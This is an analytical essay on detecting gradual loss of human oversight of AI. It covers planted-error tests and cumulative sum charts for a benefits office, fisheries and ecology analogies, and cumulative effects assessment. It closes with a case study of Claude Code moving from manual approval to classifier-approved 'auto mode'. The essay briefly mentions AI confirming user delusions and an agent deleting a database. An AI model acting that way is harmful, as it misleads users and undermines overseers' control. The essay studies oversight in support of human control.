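An office can test how it responds to errors by sending files for invented claimants through the whole process, with payments and letters blocked at the end. Suppose it plants 100 errors in these files. Caseworkers notice 70 and reject 55 of those drafts, but the office corrects only 30 before the date on which a real claimant would have lost money. The office would then have to find out why caseworkers approved 15 drafts they knew were wrong, and why it didn't correct another 25 in time after caseworkers had rejected them.

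## Telling a slow decline from noise and deciding when to act

If the benefits office plants errors every quarter, the share that caseworkers catch will vary partly by chance. Caseworkers who catch 60% of errors in the long run will usually score between about 50% and 70% in a quarter with 100 planted errors. A score of 54% may be due to chance, or it may be one step in a long decline. The office needs a way to tell the difference, and it should decide in advance what to do if the decline is real.

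### Adding up small shortfalls

Suppose a manager investigates whenever the catch rate drops by 5 points or more from one quarter to the next. The rate then falls from 60% to 52%, dropping 2 points each quarter. She never investigates, because her rule uses a rolling baseline and no single drop reaches 5 points.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the shortfalls from a fixed target. *Application of Cusum Method landings for In season detection of fishery condition*, a paper for an American fishery council, traces the method to E. S. Page's work in 1954. For a measure that shouldn't fall, the formula is:

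*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + target − *x*ₜ − *k*)

*S*ₜ is the running total, *x*ₜ is the latest reading, and *k* is the allowance, a shortfall small enough to ignore. The total can't go below zero, so a good year can't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a level the office chose beforehand.

With a target of 60%, an allowance of 2.5 points and an alarm level of 10, the same decline looks like this:

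| Quarter | Catch rate | Drop since last quarter | Shortfall from target | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 58% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 56% | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 54% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 52% | 2 | 8 | 10.5 |

The alarm goes off in the fifth quarter. If the catch rate fell by only half a point a quarter, the alarm would go off after 11 quarters, at 54.5%. The catch rate would have fallen less by then, despite the longer delay.

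The allowance also sets how much loss the office will tolerate indefinitely. A lasting fall from 60% to 58% would set off the alarm only by chance.

### False alarms and delay

A lower alarm level detects a decline sooner but produces more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for the office if it plants 100 errors a quarter. The delay is the time to detect a sudden, lasting fall in the catch rate from 60% to 55%.

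| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 years | 2.6 quarters |
| 10 | 11 years | 4.4 quarters |
| 15 | 33 years | 6.4 quarters |
| 20 | about 100 years | 8.4 quarters |

The averages can make false alarms seem rarer than they are in practice. With an alarm level of 10, the office has roughly a one-in-four chance of a false alarm within the first three years. Mesnil and Petitgas (2009), in *Detection of changes in time-series of indicators using CUSUM control charts*, give a similar example in which false alarms come after 120 readings on average, but a quarter come within 36. They therefore advise fisheries scientists to check the whole distribution as well as the average.

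A different chart wouldn't remove the trade-off. Mesnil and Petitgas cite a 1986 proof that, among charts with similar false alarm rates, the cumulative sum has the shortest expected delay. More data would help. If the office planted 360 errors a quarter instead of 100, it could lower the alarm level from 10 to about 3, keep the same rate of false alarms, and detect the fall in under two quarters on average.

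These figures assume the office knows its starting catch rate. If it estimated 60% from a single quarter with 100 planted errors, the true rate could easily have been 55%. In that case, the alarm would probably go off within a year or so even though nothing had changed. Using a year of data with 400 planted errors would narrow the margin of error from about 10 points either way to about 5. False alarms also become more common if bad quarters tend to follow one another, for example because an experienced caseworker is on long leave.

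Mesnil and Petitgas treat how large a change must be to matter, and how much risk of a false alarm is acceptable, as policy questions that scientists should settle with managers and other affected people. For decisions that could leave a claimant without rent money, I would accept more false alarms, as long as the first response to an alarm takes little effort.

### What the chart would have shown for North Sea cod

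Mesnil and Petitgas applied the method to research surveys of North Sea cod. Experts had agreed to use 1985–1994 as the reference period, and the running total crossed the alarm level in 1999. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing, did not recommend closing the cod fishery until 2001, after arguments about misreported catches and possible biases in its analysis. Mesnil and Petitgas suggest that the chart might have allowed scientists to recommend strong action earlier.

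That two-year lead depends on the choice of rule. Petitgas (2009), in *The CUSUM out-of-control table to monitor changes in fish stock status*, tracked eight indicators of the same stock in five categories and raised an alarm only if at least three categories gave a signal. Cod began maturing at smaller sizes in 1997, their numbers gave a signal from 1999, and their distribution gave one from 2001, so the combined alarm came in 2001, the same year as the advice to close the fishery.

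Both analyses were done by people who already knew that the stock had declined. They show that the method can detect a real decline in noisy data, but not that it would have changed anyone's decision in 1999.

An office could use both kinds of rule. A signal from one indicator could lead to a quick check, such as a second round of planted errors, and signals from several could require the office to hand less work to AI.

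### How long it takes to establish a trend

Ecologists often need more than a decade of data to establish that a population is growing or shrinking. In *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, White (2019) took 822 series of yearly counts, each at least 35 years long, and cut them into every shorter run of consecutive years. For each population, he then looked for the shortest length at which 80% of the runs showed a statistically significant trend.

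Detecting a trend took 15.9 years on average. About 72% of the populations needed at least 10 years, and 31% needed at least 20. The time depended mostly on how strong the trend was, how much the numbers varied and how closely one year resembled the next. The species' lifespan and other biological traits were of little use in predicting it, so White advises against using one standard number of years for every species. Most of the populations were birds, and the analysis looked only for straight-line trends.

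The office shouldn't adopt the 16-year figure, because it can take readings more often and its data vary for different reasons. But it would still need years to establish a slow decline. Suppose the catch rate falls by 1 point a quarter and the office plants 100 errors each quarter. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant straight-line trend, it would need 14 quarterly readings, or about three and a half years. By then, the catch rate would have fallen by 13 points. With 360 planted errors a quarter, it would need 10 readings.

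A cumulative sum chart with an alarm level of 10 would usually detect this decline after about seven quarters. It is faster than the trend test partly because it uses a known target, while the trend test has to estimate both the starting level and the slope from the readings.

The AI system may change several times in seven quarters. If the office starts a new series with each version, it may never collect enough readings to detect a slow decline. It should keep one series across versions, based on the set of planted errors whose types and difficulty stay the same, and mark each new version on the chart. The office might still have to work out whether a new version has made its caseworkers less careful.

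Testing more teams can partly make up for having fewer years of data. Research by Rhodes and Jonzén, cited by White, found that adding sites is more useful than adding years when populations at different sites vary independently, but less useful when they rise and fall together. Teams that use the same AI system and had the same training will probably change together, so ten of them may provide much less information than ten unrelated teams.

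Waiting for certainty can do harm. White gives the example of the eastern North Pacific gray whale, for which 11 years of data would have been enough to assess its recovery, eight years before officials took it off the endangered list. The same delay could be far more harmful for a declining species, and White warns that a trend may become detectable only when it is too late to act. He suggests that precaution may be more appropriate in such cases. The office could apply this to steps that are hard to reverse, such as cutting the last post held by someone who can assess claims by hand. It shouldn't need a statistically significant decline before it refuses to make that cut.

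### Can statistics warn of a sudden collapse?

Some ecosystems change abruptly after long, gradual pressure. A clear lake, for example, can turn murky and stay that way. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) proposed that many different systems might show similar statistical signs as they approach such a tipping point.

The idea is that a system becomes slower to recover from small disturbances, like a marble in a bowl that is getting flatter. A simple model shows what this does to the data:

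*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* × *x*ₜ + random shock

Here *x* is the distance from the normal state and *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. After five periods, 3% of a disturbance remains if *a* is 0.5, and 59% remains if *a* is 0.9. The variance of *x* is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*², so it roughly quadruples as *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and for readings that increasingly resemble the ones just before them.

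*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) supported the theory with a lake experiment. Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But the researchers knew what they were doing to the lake and which changes to look for.

The signals have done worse in ordinary monitoring data. Gsell (2016) looked at five freshwater ecosystems that had changed suddenly and found signals in several of them, sometimes years in advance. However, the indicators varied in reliability and often gave conflicting results.

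O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, ran a broader test that included lakes where no such transition had occurred. They examined 18 groups of plant and animal plankton in nine lakes and classified only 4 as having passed the kind of tipping point the theory describes. Some of the others had changed abruptly in other ways.

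Most methods did no better than chance at telling which series were heading for a tipping point. The best one, which combined several plankton series, was right about 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both results were uncertain enough that they could have come from guessing. The methods did this poorly even though the researchers had chosen the data processing that gave each one its best chance in the lakes with transitions.

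One machine learning model correctly flagged 92% of the monthly series that were approaching a tipping point, but correctly cleared only 20% of the others. A version trained on scaled data correctly flagged 12% and correctly cleared 77%. An office that relied on such a tool could get alarms for most series or for few of them, depending on whether the training data were scaled.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, review the conditions under which these signals can work. Records of AI oversight would probably fail most of them:

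- The pressure has to build up slowly compared with the system's own recovery. An office may get a new AI system overnight, and there may be no signal before a collapse that comes from a rapid change or a single shock.
- The office would need readings frequent enough to show how it recovers from small disturbances, and about 30 to 50 of them in each window it analyses. With quarterly tests, one window would take roughly 8 to 12 years. Weekly tests would take less than a year, but 120 planted errors a month is only about 28 a week, so chance alone would move the catch rate by 9 points or so in a typical week.
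- The way of measuring has to stay the same. A new instrument can change the variance of the data, and so can a new version of the review software.
- The system needs a tipping point of the right type. Human oversight could conceivably have one, for instance if experienced reviewers leave and nobody remains to train their successors, but nobody has demonstrated it. Near some tipping points, variance falls instead of rising.

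Even a correct signal wouldn't tell the office when the collapse would happen. I wouldn't use these statistics for oversight, but the idea of measuring recovery is useful without them. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend measuring it more directly where possible, by disturbing a system and timing its return to normal. An office can do this whenever it runs a manual drill or its AI system goes down. If the backlog from a one-day outage took two days to clear in 2024 and nine days in 2026, the office has become less able to cope without AI, whether or not a tipping point exists.

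### Deciding in advance who must act

An alarm achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. A trigger is an indicator value, set in advance, at which someone must act.

Fisheries scientists use limit reference points in a similar way. The limit for spawning stock, called Blim, is the quantity of adult fish below which they expect the stock to produce too few young. They can also connect a statistical alarm to a response. For example, Pazhayamadom (2016) describes a harvest control rule that uses a cumulative sum chart to manage fishing when only simple indicators are available.

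The benefits office could write its trigger as follows:

| Part | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The running total exceeds 10 | Managers who choose the value after seeing the results can always pick one that they haven't reached |
| Owner | The head of internal audit, who reports to the board | The claims department meets its deadlines by using AI, so it has a reason to explain the alarm away |
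| First response | Within ten working days, a second caseworker starts checking every refusal, and the auditor repeats the test | The alarm may be false, so the first step should be easy to reverse |
| If the second test confirms the fall | The AI system stops refusing claims without a caseworker's agreement, and the office hands it no new tasks | The office needs to restore its oversight before it delegates more |
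| End | The measures stay until the running total is back to zero, and the target stays at 60% | One good quarter may be luck |

The owner needs the authority to order the response without asking the claims department for permission. The minimum levels of human participation that Moon and Boudreaux propose could serve as additional triggers.

The rule against changing the target matters because an alarm puts pressure on managers to change it. Suppose the catch rate has fallen to 52% and managers decide that this is normal now that the AI system makes subtler errors. They reset the target to 52% and the running total to zero. If the decline continues at 2 points a quarter, the next alarm comes at 44% and, after another reset, the third comes at 36%. By then the office has responded to three alarms, and its catch rate has fallen 24 points in total.

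With the target still at 60%, the running total can fall only if the catch rate recovers. From 10.5, five quarters at 60% would bring the total back to zero. If the office needs a new target, for example because the law has changed, it should follow the steps for revising a baseline.

### When people know the limit and go past it

Fisheries also show that a limit may achieve little if the people who set catches can treat it as advice. The Scottish Government's *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*, a record of fisheries negotiations, notes that ICES advised a catch of 0 tonnes for Northern Shelf cod in 2026. ICES also calculated a less cautious option of at most 12,280 tonnes, with none taken from the southern part of the stock.

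The three parties agreed on 14,034 tonnes, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, EU and UK strike 2026 fisheries deal with major quota cuts*. This was 44% less than the year before, so the advice probably had some effect, but it was still 14% more than the less cautious option. SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea* reports ICES's finding that any fishing of the southern cod would take them below their biomass limits.

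In October 2026, ICES again advised a zero catch, and 29 scientists urged the British government to follow the science (Cahill, *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters*, 2026). Norway's marine research institute said in *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (Havforskningsinstituttet, 2026) that two of the three parts of the stock were below the critical level.

Governments knew the limit and the advice, so detection wasn't the problem. But they were also negotiating over jobs and income, and they could choose a higher number. A claims department that has to approve its own slowdown is in a similar position.

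A limit can also fail because it covers only one activity. According to the Scottish Government record, herring that spawn in the western Baltic in spring are below their limit, and the advice since 2019 has been to catch none. Boats still catch some because these herring mix with North Sea herring, which the boats are allowed to fish. Similarly, an office might stop its AI system from refusing disability claims but still let it write the medical summaries that caseworkers rely on to refuse them.

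Governments sometimes keep within scientific advice. For 2027, EU ministers raised the catch limit for central Baltic herring by 71% but kept it below the level scientists had recommended, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026). The board may also have good reason to override a trigger, such as when a flood leaves thousands of people waiting for emergency payments. The office should allow this only if the board publishes its reasons and sets an end date, because a temporary exception can otherwise easily become the norm.

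### Showing slow change as a yes or a no

Board members may not react to a gently declining curve. Experiments with climate data suggest that a yes-or-no record could make the same decline more noticeable.

The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, the town had escaped dramatic floods and wildfires, but residents could no longer skate on the lake because it had not frozen over for several years in a row. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested whether a record of freezing affects people more than a record of temperatures. They showed each person a graph of a fictional town's winters, which plotted either the average temperature each year or whether the lake had frozen. The two sets of data had equally strong trends.

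People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw temperatures did. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The result was similar with real data. NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Perceived impact of climate change by NOMIS researchers* (2025) reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54) across experiments with 799 people. The average person who saw the lake record therefore rated the impact higher than about 66% of those who saw temperatures.

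A follow-up experiment with about 400 people suggested a reason. Those who saw the yes-or-no record were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it had happened. The researchers call the sudden shift an illusion because the underlying change was gradual.

A counterpart for an organization could be the question "Could this team run payroll by hand this quarter?" The team would answer it with a drill, using copies of real data, and would pass if it calculated everyone's pay correctly within three working days without AI. An invented record might look like this:

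| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |

Most board members would understand this without knowing any statistics. Nobody has tested whether it would make them act, and the climate experiments measured only what people perceived. The illusion could also mislead a board into blaming something that happened in early 2026, such as a software update, for a loss of skill that had been going on for years.

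A yes-or-no record is also a poor way to detect a decline early. The payroll team might have finished the drill in one day at the start of 2024 and in almost three by the end of the year, but the record would show four passes. The team should write down how long each drill takes and plot the times on a cumulative sum chart. It should also define a pass before the first drill, since a manager who extends the limit from three days to five could turn several later failures into passes.

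## Adding up changes across organizations and public institutions

A government could run drills and set triggers in every department, see no alarms, and still be unable to take its work back from AI. This could happen if several departments were counting on the same people or the same supplier. To detect this, somebody has to add up the changes that different organizations approved separately.

### A large decision made in small pieces

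Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland on the Connecticut and Massachusetts coasts disappeared, although nobody planned it. People converted hundreds of small tracts, each through a separate decision. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, argued that the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked.

The phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, who used it to describe how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but they repeatedly chose to drive, fly or take the bus, and together those choices ended the service.

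Unlike the losses in Pauly's essay, these don't depend on anyone forgetting the past. The residents of Ithaca could have remembered their trains perfectly and still lost them, because nobody asked them whether to keep the service. So a fixed baseline would not have been enough, and someone also needed the authority to decide about the combined effect of individual choices.

Odum thought higher authorities rarely step in. In his view, agencies get caught up in their own procedures and leave decisions to lower levels by default. Politicians find it easier to rule on one piece of land than to plan for a region, and scientists earn grants and tenure by solving small problems. He wanted planners and scientists to learn to think about whole systems but didn't expect many to do so. His essay is a short argument from examples, and his claim about what the public would have chosen is a guess.

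Public bodies can adopt AI in the same way. A unit head can approve a tool for their unit, but nobody may ever ask the minister whether the department should become unable to work without it.

### How a cumulative effects assessment works

Environmental regulators have a procedure for this problem, called cumulative effects assessment. The main American guide is *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), from the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the US president. The act, known as NEPA, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A cumulative effect is the combined environmental effect of a project and all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. According to the guide, the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the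 San Francisco Bay delta.

It sets out eleven steps, which come down to these:

1. Choose the thing to protect, such as a trout fishery. An ordinary review starts with the project and asks what it will do. This one starts with the fishery and asks how much more it can take.
2. Set boundaries in space and time. The area should follow the river basin and not the county line, and the period should include earlier damage and effects that outlast the project. If the boundaries are too wide, the work becomes unmanageable, and if they are too narrow, it misses important effects.
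3. List the past, present and planned actions that affect the fishery, including private ones.
4. Assess their joint effect against a baseline and, if possible, a threshold beyond which the fishery deteriorates. Effects may simply add up, partly cancel out, or make one another worse.
5. Change the plan if the total is too large, then monitor what happens.

Suppose the trout in a river need at least 70% of its normal summer flow, and five farms each apply to take 8% of that flow. Each application looks harmless because one farm alone would leave 92%. But four farms would leave 68%, which is too little for the trout, and all five would leave 60%.

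NEPA reviews compare a project with a "no-action alternative", meaning what would happen without the project. For the fifth farm, the no-action alternative is a river that has already lost 32% of its water. A reviewer who used only this comparison would be relying on a rolling baseline, so the procedure also requires a list of past actions.

### A weak record, and now weaker rules

From 1978, the council's regulations required American agencies to consider cumulative effects, but agencies often did it badly. In a typical year in the 1990s, they prepared about 45,000 short environmental assessments and only 450 full impact statements. The short assessments are used to judge whether a single project's effects are significant, so they tend to underestimate the total effect. The guide cites a study by McCold and Holman of 89 short assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative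 effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

Full statements could fail as well. One, for a highway expansion, left out the growth the road would encourage, which would exceed the state's planning limits by 100%. Agencies spent years in court over how broad their analysis had to be. These figures are old, but they show that a legal duty to add up changes doesn't ensure that anyone does it properly.

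Most of that duty no longer exists. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of all the council's NEPA regulations, a process begun in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order on which the regulations were based, and the council concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies without that order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*, the requirement to consider cumulative effects was in those regulations. The act itself, as amended in 2023, refers to "reasonably foreseeable effects".

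Agencies still have their own procedures, but many have narrowed them. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that several have replaced most or all of their regulations with non-binding guidance. In February 2026 the Department of the Interior rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

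Congress is changing the law too. In December 2026, President Trump signed a bill that CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. A separate bill, the SPEED Act, would conflict directly with cumulative assessment, because the text in a U.S. House of Representatives report would forbid agencies to consider effects related to separate existing or future projects.

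Supporters of these changes reasonably complain that reviews have delayed useful infrastructure, and in 2025 the Supreme Court agreed that NEPA had grown from a modest procedural requirement into a roadblock. A review that has to consider everything can go on indefinitely, and opponents can always sue over what it left out. An assessment of AI projects should therefore protect one or two clearly defined things and fit on a few pages.

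### Five projects and three experts

Suppose a national benefits agency has approved five AI projects since 2022. Each keeps "a human in the loop" because a caseworker approves every decision. If the AI system in any project fails, senior assessors are supposed to take over its difficult cases. The agency has three senior assessors, who can work a combined 105 hours a week, and all five project files list the same three as the fallback.

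| Project, in order of approval | Expert hours needed per week if the AI fails | Passes its own check? | Hours needed if all approved systems fail | Share the three experts could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability claims | 90 | Yes | 90 | 100% |
| Housing supplement | 60 | Yes | 150 | 70% |
| Fraud checks | 40 | Yes | 190 | 55% |
| Hardship grants | 30 | Yes | 220 | 48% |
| Overpayments | 80 | Yes | 300 | 35% |

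Every project manager can truthfully report that the experts have enough time for that project. But once the agency had approved the second system, it could no longer cover a general failure, and after the fifth it could cover about a third of the work. If one expert resigned, 70 hours would remain, and the disability and overpayment projects would both fail their own checks on the same day, although neither project had changed.

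A cumulative assessment would start with what needs protecting, for example the agency's ability to decide difficult cases without AI for four weeks. It should cover the period from 2021, before the first project, through to projects that managers have planned but not yet approved. It should include any contractor that does part of the work. It should also count decisions unrelated to AI, such as closing the training course that used to produce new senior assessors.

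The combined effect of the changes may be worse than the sum of their separate effects. If the experts spend their days answering questions about five systems, they decide fewer full claims themselves and may get out of practice. Some effects may also cancel out. For example, a tool that summarizes medical files could make manual work faster, but only if it keeps running when the other systems fail.

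The agency would need nine experts to cover all 300 hours. It could reasonably decide that this is too many, since a general failure may be unlikely and some cases can wait. But it should make that decision openly, and set a minimum level of cover, before it approves a sixth project. A ledger would help if each new project had to list expert hours that no other project had claimed. Someone above the project managers would have to be responsible for it, because none of the managers can see the total or has much reason to ask about it.

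### What government inventories can add

Some governments publish lists of the AI systems they use, which could serve as the "list all actions" step for a whole country. The US inventory for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses, up from about 700 for 2023. Britain and the Netherlands also have public registers of algorithms.

These counts measure adoption rather than who is in control, and they are hard to compare over time. For the 2024 inventory, the White House budget office asked agencies to identify uses that affected people's rights or safety. In 2025 it replaced those two labels with a single "high-impact" category. A later change in the number of high-stakes uses could come from the new label, better reporting, or a real change in what agencies do. A government should therefore publish the count under both definitions.

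Even a complete inventory would not show the problem of the three experts, because each of the five projects would appear as a separate entry with a person in charge. It would be more useful if each entry also listed which underlying model the system uses, who could take over the work, when they last did so, and which other systems depend on the same people. Names could stay internal, since an auditor needs them only to find duplicates.

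### What 1.5 million conversations can show

The largest direct measurement so far for the public as a whole is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't fit their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values. One AI model filtered out conversations where these were unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind.

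| Kind | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | A user relies on the AI to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the study, which also reports that mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Rates varied a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day involving severely distorted beliefs.

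The researchers needed older conversations to look for a trend, but Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

It is unclear why potentially disempowering exchanges became a larger share of rated conversations. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they may rate different things as the AI improves. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about simple failures and 20 potentially disempowering exchanges (2%). If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the same 20 exchanges make up 2.5% of the remaining 800 conversations. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't explain the whole rise, because rates also went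 up within those topics.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average. Their ratings fell below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well, so a satisfaction survey would probably miss these cases.

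The study can't show whether institutions are losing control, and the researchers don't claim that it does. It covered one company's consumer product, one conversation at a time, so it couldn't track changes in a person from week to week, let alone in a department. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out most loss of skill. For example, it doesn't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is sensible for one traveller, but a ministry needs to know whether any of its staff can still do the work when the tool fails. It could lose the last people with that ability even if every official's conversations with an AI assistant were healthy.

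### What breaks down at the scale of a society

An office can keep one team free of AI for comparison, but a whole society has no such control group. Countries that adopt AI later are poor substitutes because they differ in wealth and law, and their officials may already use the same chatbots. Comparing towns that adopt at different times is more practical, but it misses effects that reach all of them. Suppose reviewers' catch rate falls by 12 points in towns that use AI. It also falls by 5 points in towns that don't, because the national training college has closed for lack of demand. A before-after-control-impact study would subtract the 5 points from the 12 and attribute a loss of 7 points to AI, but if AI caused the college to close, the loss due to AI is the full 12.

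Competition may lead organizations to give up human oversight even when they can see the loss. Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year with careful human review. If only one drops the review, it can cut its prices and earn $13 million, while its rival's profit falls to $6 million. If both drop it, they each earn $9 million. Each insurer does better by dropping the review, whatever the other does, so both end up with less profit and less oversight than they started with. An enforced minimum level of human review for both insurers could prevent this, but better measurement alone wouldn't. Competition of this kind is one way the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue after people had noticed it.

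Many institutions may also rely on the same few models. Suppose each of the benefits agency's five AI systems has a 2% chance of failing in any week. If they fail independently, two or more will fail in the same week about once in five years. If all five run on one model and fail whenever it does, the three experts will face all five failures at once about once a year. None of the five project files would include this risk, because each covers only one system's chance of failing.

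Shared models can also make appeals less reliable as evidence of mistakes. Suppose an independent tribunal overturns 60 of every 100 wrong refusals that claimants appeal. If the tribunal then starts using the same model the office used in refusing the claims, it may repeat the model's mistakes and overturn only 20. The office's record would appear to improve even though it was making as many mistakes as before. Auditors should find out which models the tribunal uses before they treat its decisions as independent.

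The people who monitor these changes also depend on AI. *Who's in Charge?* used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. There was hardly an alternative, since reading them at five minutes each would take about 125,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 70 people. The researchers compared the ratings with human labels on a smaller set, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is reassuring, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating that is one level off can still record a moderate case as mild.

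A public monitor could guard against drift in its ratings by having people rate a few hundred random cases every year without AI, and by testing both the people and the software on a fixed set of old cases. If their ratings diverged, the monitor would know that at least one of them had changed. But if the people had learned the job by studying the software's ratings, both might change in the same way, and the test would not detect it.

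## A worked case: human approval in a coding assistant, 2025 to 2026

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can edit a programmer's files and run commands on their computer. In 2025 it normally asked for permission before doing either. By the end of 2026, a second AI model was giving that permission by default. The public record of this change includes dates, usage figures and a test with planted errors, so the procedure for the benefits office can be tried on a real case. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

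The quantity to track is human control over single actions: whether a person sees a command before it runs, can tell when it is dangerous, and can stop it. The obvious fixed baseline is 2025 practice, when people approved actions one at a time.

### How the default changed

The approvals passed from people to the model in these steps:

- In 2025, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's explicit approval to edit files or run commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Users could already switch on automatic approval, which let it act without asking.
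- On 24 March 2026, Anthropic, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), introduced an optional "auto mode", in which a classifier (the second AI model) approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It started as a preview for customers on the Team plan.
- In May, Anthropic extended the option to its Pro plan, and in June Anthropic offered it to customers who reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. All users could choose it from 10 July.
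- By mid-July, Anthropic had renamed the mode that asks for approval. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* give its old name as "default" and its new one as "Manual".
- On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced this a week earlier, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch on the day. Users who had pinned a different default kept it.
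- On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

Users can still return to Manual with a keyboard shortcut. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, and no longer only on those plans.

Each step was small compared with the one before. An option reached a few more customers, then there was a new label, then a different default that anyone could change back. The total change since 2025 is much larger. A programmer who started using Claude Code in September 2026 may never have approved commands one at a time. She is like Pauly's young scientist, although nobody seems to have asked such users whether they know how the product used to work.

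### What the usage figures show

People had begun to stop approving actions one by one before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

These percentages compare people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show a trend over time. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The surveys of older and younger fishers had a similar weakness.

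The indicator's meaning has also changed. Before March 2026, automatic approval meant that actions ran without review, whereas in auto mode the classifier reviews them. Since August, new users have started in auto mode without choosing it. Anyone who continues the series should separately count unreviewed actions, actions approved by the classifier, and actions approved by a person.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between a user's request and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt. But Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

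Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

The study's only figure for human intervention over time comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate supports the idea that staff intervened less because Claude needed less help, but it doesn't show whether they were still watching as closely.

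Data from outside the company suggest that interruptions are a small part of how people correct an agent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from public software projects, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7%, mostly by correcting it or reporting a failure. Such corrections can fix a badly written function, but they come too late to prevent an agent from deleting a database.

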